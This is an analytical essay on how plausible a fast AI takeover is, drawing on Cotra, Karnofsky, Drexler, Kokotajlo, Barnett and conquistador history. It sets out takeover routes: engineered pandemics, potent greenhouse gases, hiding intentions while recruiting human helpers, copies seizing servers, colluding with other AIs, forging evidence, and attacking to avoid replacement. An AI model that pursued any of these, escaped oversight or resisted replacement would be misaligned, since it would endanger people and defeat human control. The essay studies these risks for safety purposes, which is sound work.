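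- **Engineered diseases** might succeed. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the species. A combination of diseases could perhaps come close to killing everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to find the communities that had isolated themselves.
- **Greenhouse gases** much stronger than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet uninhabitable. A few hundred million tonnes would be enough, which is less than the amount of plastic that people make each year. The AI would have to organise the production without anyone stopping it.

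The team concluded that to succeed by any of these methods, an AI would need to have extinction as its goal, gain control of the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to keep running without human maintenance. In the disease scenario, the infrastructure that AI relies on now "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died, according to the report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

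Extinction is a harder goal than takeover. An AI that wanted lasting control could ignore a few thousand survivors in Antarctica, and an AI that kept people working would not have to replace them. Heating the planet would take much too long to count as a fast takeover. But the list of requirements is still useful, because three of the four depend on technology. More automation gives an AI more physical systems to control, makes it less dependent on people for maintenance, and reduces the number of people it has to persuade.

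### How soon could AI manage without people?

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI testing organisation METR, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could maintain itself and keep growing after every human had died. It would need to control mines, factories and power stations, and the robots to run them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks it is more likely than not that AI will become self-sufficient within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robotics for years, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

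Part of the disagreement is about what limits today's robots. According to Cotra, companies are making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but these are not very useful yet. She suspects the main problem is their software, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, whereas a robot that can dance may still find this difficult.

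Lee and Cotra also disagree about how quickly robots would spread once they worked. Lee expects it to take ten to twenty years to go from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. He gives the example of Starship, a company whose small delivery robots seemed to work well when he visited six years earlier. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Cotra replies that if production of good robots were doubling every year, it would be reasonable to extrapolate the trend, as people do for solar panels and batteries.

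The number of robots available for work depends heavily on how long each one lasts. As a rough calculation, suppose that factories make 10,000 robots this year and that production doubles annually. After ten years they will have made about 10 million. If every robot still works and can operate day and night, each could do the work of about four people with 40-hour weeks, so they could replace about 40 million workers. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, so this would be about enough. But if each robot lasts only a week and nobody can repair it, fewer than 100,000 will be working at any time in the tenth year. Worn-out parts, such as the elbow motors Lee is concerned about, could therefore reduce the number of working robots by a factor of about a hundred.

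Full self-sufficiency may matter less than how many people an AI still needs. Cotra imagines workers with cameras and earpieces who carry out physical tasks on an AI's instructions. If an AI needed only a few thousand such workers, it could perhaps find enough volunteers or force enough people to help. She asks whether a thousand might be enough. Lee thinks this is far too low, because the tasks that machines can't do are spread across the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1 percent of the work, somebody has to be at that mine.

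In Kremer's model, these tasks are weak steps in a long process. People who do only 1 percent of the work can still stop all of it if nothing can replace them. Automating the first 90 percent of the work in power stations and chip factories may therefore weaken people's position much less than automating the last few percent.

### One AI in three societies

Comparing the same hypothetical hostile AI in three different societies shows how the premises work together. The AI is as good as the best human experts at every intellectual task, knows everything that was publicly known in 2026, and runs on the computers of one data centre. In each society, the data centre starts with electricity and a connection to whatever communication network exists. The AI's absolute capability is therefore the same in all three.

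In **1900**, the network consists of telegraph and telephone lines. Almost no machine takes instructions over a wire, so anything the AI wants done requires a person. The AI knows far more than people do, including how to make penicillin, jet aircraft and nuclear weapons. A government might protect it in exchange for that knowledge, and over several decades it could become very powerful. But building the industries these inventions need would take years.

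Nobody in 1900 could make replacement chips for the AI, either. Lee thinks that if everyone in today's semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. In 1900 the machines would be missing too. A fast takeover looks almost impossible, and anyone who discovered the AI's plans could stop it by cutting a cable.

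In 2026, the AI can rent computers or break into them, and leave copies of itself in other countries. It can earn money online and pay people who don't know who is employing them. It can also reach some vehicles, pumps and power systems, so it could do a great deal of damage in a few days. But it still depends on tens of millions of people, and lasting control would require most of them to keep working. It would have to deceive, bribe or threaten them. That might be possible within months, but an AI that relied on threats would have to keep them credible for years.

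In a fully automated economy, robots run the mines, power stations and chip factories, and they build and repair other robots. If the AI gains control of enough of these robots, it no longer needs anyone's cooperation, so a general strike would have no effect on it. It could take lasting control about as quickly as it could spread its software.

| Society | What the AI can operate directly | Whom it needs | Prospects for a fast takeover |
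|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | Almost nothing | People for every physical task, and nobody can make its chips | Almost none |
| 2026 | Computers and some networked equipment | Tens of millions of workers | Possible only if people keep working for it |
| Fully automated | Any robots it can gain control of | Nobody | Good, if it can gain control of enough robots |

Moving from 1900 technology to 2026 technology lets the AI cause harm much faster, but leaves it dependent on human labour. Full automation removes that dependence. So the danger may rise slowly over a long period of technological progress and then sharply near the end, when machines take over the last jobs that people can refuse to do.

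The third case is unrealistic, however, because the AI would be out of date. A society whose robots can run chip factories unaided must already have very capable AI to control them, and the older AI might not gain control of even one factory. It would be a serious threat only if it were better than the AI systems already in charge, or if those systems joined it. The table is based on the assumption that the AI can get access, and full automation doesn't help it do that.

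### Large numbers of human-level AIs

Holden Karnofsky thinks that AI systems could defeat humanity without being much more intelligent than people, as long as there were enough of them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines a system developed in about 2036 that can do any work a person can do remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy. Karnofsky estimates, using figures from a report by Cotra, that the computers that trained it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

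This would be more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, and roughly 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and research how to run more copies on each one. Karnofsky expects them to need a safe base, which he calls an "AI headquarters". They might get human allies to buy property for them, or secretly use the servers of the company that believes it controls them. From there they could develop weapons, break into other computers and recruit more people, until they were strong enough to fight openly.

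His scenario doesn't require robots that can do everything, because the AI could also use human workers. With several hundred million copies of itself, it could assign several to watch and direct each of the tens of millions of workers it needed. It would still have to get them to obey, and Lee hopes people would refuse to live like that. But it could pay some and threaten others, and many might not know they were working for an AI.

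Having many workers helps less when a task is a long chain of difficult steps. Kremer's model assumes that within a chain, one good worker is worth more than any number of poor ones, and that different workers' mistakes are independent. But copies of one AI system would tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred copies checking a plan may all miss an error that one of a hundred people might have noticed. Karnofsky's AIs would do best on work that divides into many separate pieces, such as searching software for security flaws, and worst when the whole plan depended on one judgement that they all got wrong.

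Technological progress could raise or lower the risk in this scenario. Karnofsky notes that if human-level AI arrives later than 2036, there will be more computing power and therefore more copies. He also expects that people will by default put AI systems throughout the economy, perhaps including military drones and aircraft, which would give the AIs more to take over. But he thinks a world with few AI systems could in many ways be more dangerous, because a single AI could copy itself widely with little competition for server space. The larger number of AIs in an advanced society is also a disadvantage for humanity only if they cooperate with each other, as he assumes they do.

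His scenario may also be too slow to count as a fast takeover, since secretly recruiting allies, buying property and building military equipment could take years.

### With and without nanotechnology

In many older takeover scenarios, the AI needs neither robots nor human workers because it has advanced nanotechnology. Extremely small machines could assemble molecules into almost any product, including more such machines, cheaply and in large quantities. Ribosomes in living cells do something similar when they join amino acids to make proteins. Nobody has built a general-purpose version, and it may be impossible.

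If tiny machines that copy themselves are possible, they would satisfy the premise about acting without human help better than anything else. An AI could begin with a small amount of equipment in one laboratory, so there would be no mines or factories for people to notice and bomb. Cotra takes this route seriously, and imagines AI systems in a data centre directing people and robots in biological experiments until they produce such machines. An AI that did this could become self-sufficient while ordinary robots were still clumsy. Lee thinks that enough intelligent AIs would probably find a way to make them eventually, but that it might take decades. Much depends on how quickly an AI could invent them and how much experimenting it would need.

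If nanotechnology is impossible, the AI could still try to gain power through armies, politics, business or persuasion. Most of these routes are slow. An AI-run company that outcompetes its rivals may need years to become indispensable, and a political movement has to win elections or organise a coup in one country after another. Ruling out nanotechnology therefore reduces the chance of a fast takeover more than the chance of a takeover overall. Very powerful persuasion would still be fast, because an AI that could change the minds of generals and presidents within days would already have people to carry out its plans.

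An AI without nanotechnology could use robots instead. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a post on LessWrong, describes an AI that secretly takes control of one country and has robots build more robots there. The post suggests that this might take around a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. It also says that the robot economy would have to grow to about the size of the world economy, which could be hard to hide. A year seems much too short for that unless the country is already highly automated. China's industrial growth took decades and was visible to everyone. If most of the robots already existed when the AI made its attempt, it would have far less to build and hide.

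The effects of nanotechnology would also depend on who had it first. If people developed it before very capable AI, it could allow small groups to make terrible weapons, and governments to make even worse ones. It might give governments precise weapons that they preferred to nuclear and biological ones, leaving fewer weapons of mass destruction for an AI to seize. It would probably also make computers much cheaper, so that very capable AI arrived sooner and could run more copies of itself. The technology an AI needed to operate without people would already exist, but the AI would have to take it from people who knew how to use it.

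## Other agents with the same technology

The main argument that technological progress makes a fast takeover less likely is that it also strengthens the other agents a new AI would face. An AI that seizes robots or nanotechnology has to take them from people who already know how to use them. Those people will probably have good AI too, because the chips and training methods behind one powerful system tend to produce others at about the same time. The new AI would then be one strong agent among many. This argument assumes that the new AI's own ability stays the same while everyone else's technology, especially their AI, improves.

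### The world a new AI would enter

Tomasik makes the argument in reply to Bostrom. He compares imagining human-level AI in today's world to imagining a Tyrannosaurus rex in a human city. The dinosaur belongs among the animals of its own time, and human-level AI belongs in a world that already has many slightly weaker AIs. He expects AI to exceed people at one thing after another before it exceeds them at everything, and he expects these narrower systems to help people respond to a hostile AI. For example, an AI that became an expert military planner through war games could suggest how to fight back.

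He expects such systems to spread widely because most steps towards human-level AI will be worth selling. If a technique helps an AI write software, human programmers will probably already have it in their tools. Even if a government took over the research and kept it secret, the developers would have nearly human-level AI working beside them at digital speed.

That weakens one of the strongest reasons to expect a rapid takeover, that digital minds are fast and easy to copy. An AI that thought 10,000 times faster than a person might do the work of 10,000 engineers. Tomasik expects there to be far more than 10,000 human AI developers by then, though with enough hardware the AI could copy itself until it outnumbered them. However, any rich and technically skilled group that was not too far behind could also run fast copies of its own AI, so speed would no longer be a unique advantage.

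Stock markets have automatic defences that work faster than people can react. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading made American share prices plunge within minutes, and an automatic circuit breaker stopped the fall. But the exchange had installed the circuit breaker because it knew that prices could collapse. An AI trying to take over would presumably look for a method that nobody had prepared for.

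Tomasik cautions that AI below human level could already be very disruptive, so the first dangerous system may arrive before the defenders have the tools he describes. He also thinks a balance of power between many AIs would probably give way eventually to control by one agent or alliance, partly because an AI ruler could reprogram its servants to want to obey, which no human king could do.

### Weaker AI first

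The argument depends on strong AI coming after a period of widespread weaker AI. Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI first. That version would produce almost as much military power and almost as fast economic growth as the better one.

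*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano's testable prediction that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent now. Christiano still sees about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff.

If he is right, people would have some years in which AI was obviously transforming the world but could not yet overpower it. That might be barely enough time, since a "slow" takeoff in his sense could go from 19 percent growth to 100 percent within a few years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, by contrast, thinks AI could become overwhelmingly powerful before it has changed the economy much.

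World output is also an imperfect measure of how well prepared the defenders are. Banks and armies could have excellent AI guarding their networks even while restrictions on construction and a shortage of electricity held back growth. Output could also rise sharply because of automated factories whose owners had spent almost nothing on security.

A high general level of technology does not guarantee that weaker AI comes first. A society with fusion power, advanced medicine and warehouse robots could still be unprepared if its first capable AI came from a sudden breakthrough in one laboratory. In this argument, people are protected mainly because others have AI nearly as good as the attacker's, and the rest of their technology helps much less.

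### Competing with the world economy

J. Storrs Hall, who writes about nanotechnology and AI, makes a related objection that Tomasik finds one of the more convincing. Hall argues that an AI trying to improve itself into a superpower on its own would have to outpace the entire world economy, with its billions of people, natural resources and machines. It would do much better to specialise, sell its services and buy whatever else it needs, as ambitious people do.

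The more a society knows, the harder it may be for a small project to get ahead in everything. Tomasik quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher on future technologies, who argues that growing knowledge forces people to specialise. A small group will therefore lack some of the know-how it needs to get far ahead. An AI might get around this by training copies of itself in each field, but it would need the computing power to run them all.

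Bostrom answers this kind of argument by saying that the rest of the world may have far more research capacity than one AI project, but devotes most of it to other things, such as cars, drugs and films. Tomasik replies with the example of Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Fifteen people built it in about four years, using tools that millions of others had developed. A system able to take over the world would be a much larger advance, and he thinks the main disagreement is about how many more people building it would take.

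A simpler problem with Hall's objection is that an attacker does not need to produce more than its victims. A few thousand soldiers can seize the government of a country whose economy is far larger than anything they could build. An AI could start by doing what Hall recommends. Tomasik suggests that a good way to spread would be to become a useful program that many people want to install. The AI might then quietly sabotage competing AI projects or break into computers around the world. The world economy would be helping it at that stage, because its customers would be paying for the computers it ran on.

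Hall's point is therefore stronger against an AI that tries to invent everything in secret than against one that captures what others have made. It still matters for speed, because an AI that has to win customers first will need time and will face competitors for those customers.

### A society rich in AI services

The engineer Eric Drexler developed the most detailed version of the argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He expects advanced AI to consist of many services that each do particular tasks, including developing better AI. Together, these services could reach a superintelligent level before anyone built a single agent with broad goals.

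Drexler distinguishes "supercapabilities" from "superpowers". A supercapability is an ability that is enormous by present standards. A superpower, in Bostrom's sense, is an ability that substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, so at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time. Bostrom's list includes hacking, strategic planning, social manipulation and technology development. An AI from 2060 might be able to find every flaw in the software of 2026 within seconds. That would be a supercapability, but it would not be a superpower if other AIs had already found and fixed the flaws in the software of 2060.

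The report describes how a society could use superintelligent services to prepare for hostile agents:

- AI systems compete to design attacks and defences. Simulations can favour the attackers by allowing them technology that may not be possible, while giving the defenders far more resources.
- People build the defences that survive these contests before they need them.
- Continuous surveillance puts an upper limit on what any untrusted agent could be physically capable of.
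- Security forces act on what the surveillance finds, with a comfortable margin of safety.

Drexler argues that in such a world, people could live alongside superintelligent agents that did not share their values. He also points out that mathematicians can already prove certain security properties of an operating system, and he calls such systems unhackable. That goes too far, because a proof covers only the specified properties and holds only if its assumptions are true. An attacker can still exploit a faulty chip or persuade an employee to hand over a password.

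The plan's greatest weakness is that it depends on timing. It works if the defensive services come first and nobody hostile interferes while people install them, which Drexler calls "unopposed preparation". A society that had superintelligent services for ten years before the first hostile agent appeared might be very safe, but one that got both in the same month might have no time to use its advantage. The plan also requires a lot of surveillance, which people might reasonably refuse.

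He also accepts that faster progress could undermine the balance. If a company's AI tools helped it build better ones, and it kept them to itself, it could get far ahead of its competitors. *Drexler on AI Risk* gives an example in which the United States makes an advance in the hardware that runs neural networks and classifies it. The country can then develop AI that others can't, and even if the software leaks, nobody else has the machines to run it. The essay is about one state dominating others, but the example also applies to an AI takeover. If a hostile AI emerged inside that secret programme, the only systems able to match it would be in the same programme.

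### How a project could pull ahead

Kokotajlo built a simple model to show that a project could get far ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, which people who expect many capable AIs often deny. Each project produces innovations at its own rate and decides whether to publish them or keep them private. It can use all public innovations and its own private ones, but not other projects' private ones.

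Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leading project makes 12 innovations a month and keeps them all secret. Nine rivals make 10 each and publish half, which adds 45 a month to the public pool. The leader can use those 45 and its own 12, for a total of 57, while each rival can use the 45 and the 5 it kept secret, for a total of 50. After a year, the leader can use 684 innovations and each rival can use 600. The leader's advantage grows by 7 a month, although it made only about 12 percent of the year's innovations.

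This lead is less impressive when measured in time. Each rival gains 50 innovations a month, so it will reach 684 in less than two months. With these numbers, the lead grows by 0.14 years for every year of hoarding. If progress is 10 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution and a takeover requires a three-year lead, the leader would have to hoard for about 21 years. If progress is 100 times faster and a lead of 0.3 years is enough, that falls to about two years. Kokotajlo originally overlooked this difference between a lead in ideas and a lead in time.

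The simple model leaves out two features of real research that would change the result in opposite directions. First, innovations can help people make more innovations. This would speed up the leader more than its rivals, and Kokotajlo expects the gap to grow very quickly as a result. Second, scientists in different places often discover the same thing at about the same time. Suppose 6 of the 45 innovations that rivals publish each month match ones the leader has made and kept private. The leader could then use only 51 different innovations a month, against 50 for each rival, so its lead would grow by 1 a month instead of 7.

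The model also works only if the leader keeps its secrets. Kokotajlo says private innovations become public through leaks, spying, and the sale of products that others can copy. He argues that leaks and spying would not become 10 to 100 times faster just because research did, since the people and institutions involved would be much the same. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, and still needed four more years to build its own. Investors may also be willing to wait for profits, so the leader might not need to sell products that reveal its innovations. In 2019, when Kokotajlo was writing, the AI company DeepMind had never made a profit and was costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year.

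Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology to itself but failed, because entrepreneurs and spies smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo thinks an AI project would leak less than a whole economy. That seems right for a method that a few dozen people know, but less so for a product with millions of users. A rival can learn from the product what is possible and train its own model on the product's answers, though it can't read the model's design from them.

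Rivals could also unite and withhold their discoveries from the leader. Kokotajlo doubts that this would work as well for AI as a trade embargo does for goods, because progress depends heavily on a small number of talented people talking face to face. If an alliance succeeded, he says, it could be thought of as another project, and an AI inside it might then have the decisive advantage.

He imagines the leading companies "going quiet" when AI begins to speed up research. One of them is a year ahead, but spying, sales and leaks later reduce its lead to six months. By then, he writes, six months is equivalent to 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. That would require progress to be 30 to 300 times faster. He starts with 10 to 100 times, so the scenario relies on further acceleration.

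### How quickly AI spreads in 2026

Several measurements from 2026 suggest that most leads in AI are short. In May, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best models overall. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. On Epoch's index of general capability, the median time a model stayed at the top was about seven weeks.

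If a takeover needs a lead equivalent to Kokotajlo's 30 years of the Industrial Revolution, a four-month lead is enough only when progress is 90 times as fast as it was then (360 months / 4 months). A seven-month lead is enough at about 51 times that speed, and a seven-week lead at more than 220 times.

The advantage of a four-month lead at lower speeds follows from the earlier assumption that strength doubled every ten years in the Industrial Revolution. The last column uses the ratio form with m = 1.

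| Speed of progress | Time for strength to double | Leader's strength with a four-month lead | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | 10 years | 1.02 times its rival's | 0.51 |
| 10 times faster | 1 year | 1.26 times | 0.56 |
| 30 times faster | 4 months | 2 times | 0.67 |
| 90 times faster | About 40 days | 8 times | 0.89 |

Strength here means everything a side can bring to a conflict, including factories and armies. In the last row, which is an extreme case, it would have to double about nine times as often as output does in the fastest stage of Christiano's prediction. Software might improve that fast, but it is hard to see how steelworks could. The leader in the table also faces only one rival, whereas an AI attempting a takeover could face all its rivals together.

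So the published gaps look far too short for a takeover at anything like today's speed. But they have serious limitations, most of which make them understate the real lead.

The most important limitation of these figures is that they leave out unreleased models. A company can use a new system internally for months before selling it, or never sell it at all. If it kept a model private for five months and open-weight models caught up four months after release, the real lead would be nine months, and progress 40 times faster would be enough. A hostile AI might also act before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were still being tested at the time. If companies kept their newest models private, as Kokotajlo imagines, the published gap could shrink while the real one grew, because rivals would be catching up with old models.

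Test scores can also make followers look closer to the leader than they are. A developer that wants to look competitive can train its model to do well on well-known tests, and the model may be worse at jobs nobody has thought to test. Even an equally good model is less useful to a developer with few chips. If one company can run a hundred million copies and another only ten thousand, that difference will matter more than a four-month gap in quality.

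The figure of seven weeks at the top is weaker evidence about the gap than the other two figures, because a new leader may come from the same company as the old one or beat it by a very small margin. The figure does show that no single model has stayed ahead for long.

Even without those problems, these results couldn't show whether gaps widen or narrow as technology advances, because they describe one moment in history. Cheaper chips would let more groups train good models. But if each generation of AI cost ten times as much as the last, only a few companies could stay near the front, and a more advanced society might have fewer capable rivals.

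Open-weight models give hospitals and small countries access to good AI, but attackers can download them too. Before a model can help with defence, somebody has to install it, learn to trust it and let it act when it finds an intruder.

### Which side other AIs would take

So far, the other AIs have counted as defenders. Suppose there are ten equally capable AIs, each with a strength of 1, and people without AI have a combined strength of 1. If one AI attempts a takeover, its side's chance of winning in the ratio form with m = 1 depends on what the other nine do.

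| What the other nine AIs do | Attackers' strength | Defenders' strength | Attackers' chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All defend people | 1 | 10 | 0.09 |
| Four join the attack and five defend | 5 | 6 | 0.45 |
| All stay out of it | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| All join the attack | 10 | 1 | 0.91 |

With a hundred AIs, the chance of a takeover is 0.01 if one attacks and the rest defend people, and 0.99 if they all attack. Having more AIs therefore makes people much safer or much less safe, depending on whether those AIs defend or attack them.

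Other AIs might help an attacking AI. Companies train their AIs by similar methods, and many of the AIs in use may be copies of the same system, so a flaw that makes one hostile might make others hostile too. The attacker could also break into other AIs and change them, or offer them something they want in exchange for help.

On the other hand, an AI that wanted something different from both people and the attacker would have reason to fear the attacker. If one AI gained complete control, the others might lose everything, whereas people might go on trading with them. Drexler thinks developers can make collusion harder by using diverse AIs that compete and check each other's work. This works best if the AIs really are diverse from the start, which costs more than copying one good model.

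Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, has argued that a violent takeover by one AI, or a unified group of them, is unlikely while people are still in charge. He points out that wealth among individuals, revenue among companies and military strength among countries are all very unequal, but a single person, company or country rarely has more than 80 percent of the total. He expects power among AIs to be distributed similarly unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.

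He does not think AIs would merge into a single agent either. Different projects will train different systems, and even copies of one system may want different things if each cares about what happens to itself. AIs will probably get better at cooperating, but he expects this to happen gradually, so people would see power concentrating and could respond before the AIs cooperated perfectly.

Barnett also argues that a takeover might not be worth attempting even for an AI that could manage it. War is destructive and either side might lose, so two sides willing to bargain can usually both do better with a deal. An AI that wanted wealth could work, trade and invest under the same laws as everyone else. If people were very weak, it could beat them easily, but it would also have little to fear from leaving them alone. He put the chance of a catastrophic takeover in the next 50 years at maybe 10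 percent.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI expects to own 5 percent of the world's wealth if it obeys the law and all of it if it takes over, but that the war would destroy a fifth of that wealth. If the AI cares only about its average result and gets nothing if it fails, a takeover is worth attempting when its chance of success is above 0.05 / 0.8, or about 6 percent. Strong rivals could easily push its chance below that, and the bargain would then hold. But if the AI expects its makers to replace it next year, it gets nothing by obeying the law, so even a very small chance of a successful takeover is better.

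This is a serious problem for Barnett's argument, because companies do replace their AIs often. An AI with a temporary advantage would have to use it soon or lose it, so a takeover attempt would be fast. People could try to offer the AI a lasting share of power instead, but a deal of that size is hard to arrange within a year or two, and the AI might reasonably doubt that governments would honour the deal. Barnett recognises this difficulty, and one of his proposals is to give AIs legal rights so that they have less reason to band together against people.

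People would also remain a threat to a much stronger AI as long as they could build new AIs with different goals. And an AI that expects to last millions of years would lose very little from a war that set it back by 50 years.

The statistics on wealth and power may also be the wrong comparison. Countries and companies are all run by human beings of roughly equal ability. Power is distributed much more unequally among species, since human beings control the fate of almost all other large animals. The dispute is over whether AIs would be to people as one company is to another, or as people are to chimpanzees. Barnett's evidence is better suited to a world with many AIs of similar ability, which most of the arguments here assume.

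### Sabotage between rivals

Rivals do not have to catch up with a leader if they can slow it down. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, others sabotage its project before it succeeds. They could secretly interfere with a model's training, or even bomb a data centre.

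A state has two reasons to sabotage a rival's AI project. If the rival builds a very powerful AI and keeps control of it, the rival can threaten everyone else. If the rival loses control, the AI itself can. The second reason makes the idea relevant to an AI takeover, because a state can want the project stopped without knowing which of these will happen. Hendrycks and colleagues believe sabotage is easy enough that the leading AI powers are already in this situation. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments state in advance how they would respond to specific actions, build data centres far from cities and let outsiders see some of what happens inside them.

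Sabotage, if it works, limits how long a lead can last, however fast research moves. But rivals have to know that the lead exists, and a project that hoards its innovations also hides how far ahead it is. If progress were 90 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a government that took four months to detect a breakthrough and agree on a response would act too late. Governments might also act too early and attack a project that posed no danger. A hostile AI could encourage such an attack by forging evidence against the project most likely to stop it.

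Sabotage between states does not limit competition within one country, where companies can't lawfully sabotage each other's data centres. It is also much better at preventing an AI from being built than at stopping one that has escaped. Before an escape, the target may be a single enormous data centre with its own power supply, but afterwards copies may be running on ordinary servers in several countries, including the country that would have to order the strike.

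Better satellites and AI analysts could make secret data centres easier to find, but more efficient chips and software could make them small enough to hide. Sabotage is probably easiest when training a powerful AI takes a huge, conspicuous building, as it does now. It would become harder if a few rooms of computers could do the same work.

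## What past conquests show

Much of the argument so far has rested on invented numbers, because nobody has seen an AI attempt a takeover. But small forces have often attacked large societies, and some of them won. The Spanish and Portuguese expeditions of the early sixteenth century are a useful test. Within a few decades, attackers with similar ships, weapons and habits met very different societies, so the defenders can be compared while the attackers' capability stays roughly fixed.

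### Three conquests

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses three of these expeditions to argue that an AI could take over without having more power than the rest of the world combined.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men by Kokotajlo's count, or 600 according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, a history textbook. The Aztec Empire had several million people, and its island capital, Tenochtitlan, had about 200,000. Cortés entered the city as a guest, took the emperor hostage and tried to rule through him. In the summer of 1520 the inhabitants drove out the Spaniards, who suffered heavy losses. Cortés came back in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors, and took the capital after a three-month siege.

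Francisco Pizarro reached the even larger Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, just as a civil war was ending. The winner, Atahualpa, agreed to meet him. As Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* explains, Atahualpa had some 40,000 men nearby and felt he had little to fear. The Spaniards ambushed him, collected an enormous ransom in gold and then executed him. In 1533 they captured the Inca capital, Cuzco, with the help of local allies.

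The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand men. In 1506 he helped his king plan to control the trade of the Indian Ocean by seizing its main ports, and he later captured Goa, Malacca and other ports. In 1513 he attacked Aden to close the route to the Red Sea but failed, so Kokotajlo is too generous in counting the plan as complete by that year.

| Commander | Own men at the start | Early success | More lasting result |
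|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés | 500 to 600 | Emperor hostage within a year, then expelled | Capital captured after more than two years |
| Pizarro | 168 | Emperor hostage in a day, capital within about a year | Last Inca resistance ended after 40 years |
| Afonso | About 1,000 | Several major ports within seven years | A chain of ports, but no large empire |

None of these conquests was a fast takeover, meaning one that brings lasting control within months. Cortés came close in his first year, if he really ruled through the emperor. The historian Matthew Restall doubts that he did, because much of the story comes from Cortés himself.

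In the discussion beneath *predictions questions about conquistadors*, a follow-up post, Kokotajlo argues that the important moment is when the defenders lose any realistic chance of driving the attackers out, which may be long before the attackers control everyone. That measure is reasonable, but the conquest of the Inca wasn't fast by it either, because the Inca still had a chance four years after the ambush. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled, besieged Cuzco and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements.

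On the other hand, these armies travelled on foot and waited months for ships. An AI that sent its orders over the internet would not have those delays.

### Better weapons and more experience

Kokotajlo thinks technology was necessary for these victories but cannot explain them by itself. Spanish steel, horses and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and the Inca, but armoured men could still be killed and gunpowder was scarce. Afonso's enemies sometimes had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, although they would have known the country much better than the Spaniards did.

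He attributes the rest to the conquerors being better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had practised. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, and the Portuguese had spent decades building forts along the African coast. They had learned when they could safely break a promise and how to recruit one local group against another, while their opponents had never dealt with people like them.

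Kokotajlo had relied on Wikipedia for his original post, so he wrote down predictions, then checked them against a 1,400-page history by the nineteenth-century historian William Prescott. Several of the predictions were right. Pizarro had interviewed Cortés before he set out, while the Inca knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs. The Aztecs learned about cannon, cavalry and fighting at night by losing battles, and never fully mastered the pike, which might have stopped the horses. After reading Prescott, Kokotajlo ranked horses as the most useful Spanish technology, followed by steel armour, steel weapons and guns. He had not thought of the small fleet that Cortés's men built on the lake around Tenochtitlan, and he now thinks the Spaniards might have lost without it. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading history books had not changed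 his overall opinion.

It is still disputed whether the technological advantage was small. The military historian Bret Devereaux thinks Native American armies were thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia in military technology, and that a Roman legion would have had many of the Spaniards' advantages if it could have crossed the ocean. He also describes Portuguese warships as practically unbeatable in the Indian Ocean. If he is right, the cases show what a small force can do with a large advantage in weapons.

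The Aztecs were very far behind the Spanish in a few military tools, but only modestly behind in other areas. They farmed and built very well, and Tenochtitlan was one of the largest cities in the world. This suggests that a society's general level of technology may be a poor guide to how well it would resist an AI that is far ahead in one decisive ability, such as breaking into computers.

### The dispute about disease

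Many readers thought Kokotajlo had left out the main cause, disease. Barnett, who also doubts that a single AI could take over a world of many AIs, argued that the American empires fell mostly because of smallpox and other diseases from Europe, Asia and Africa, to which the conquerors had some immunity. Smallpox had killed the previous Inca emperor and his heir, which set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Barnett also noted that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Inca. Africans already had immunity to the diseases that devastated the Americas, and malaria killed Europeans until they had quinine.

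Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success. Barnett answered that Afonso took trading ports, which is much less surprising than toppling a civilisation. Barnett's point seems right, though Malacca was a city-state with far more people and soldiers than Afonso had.

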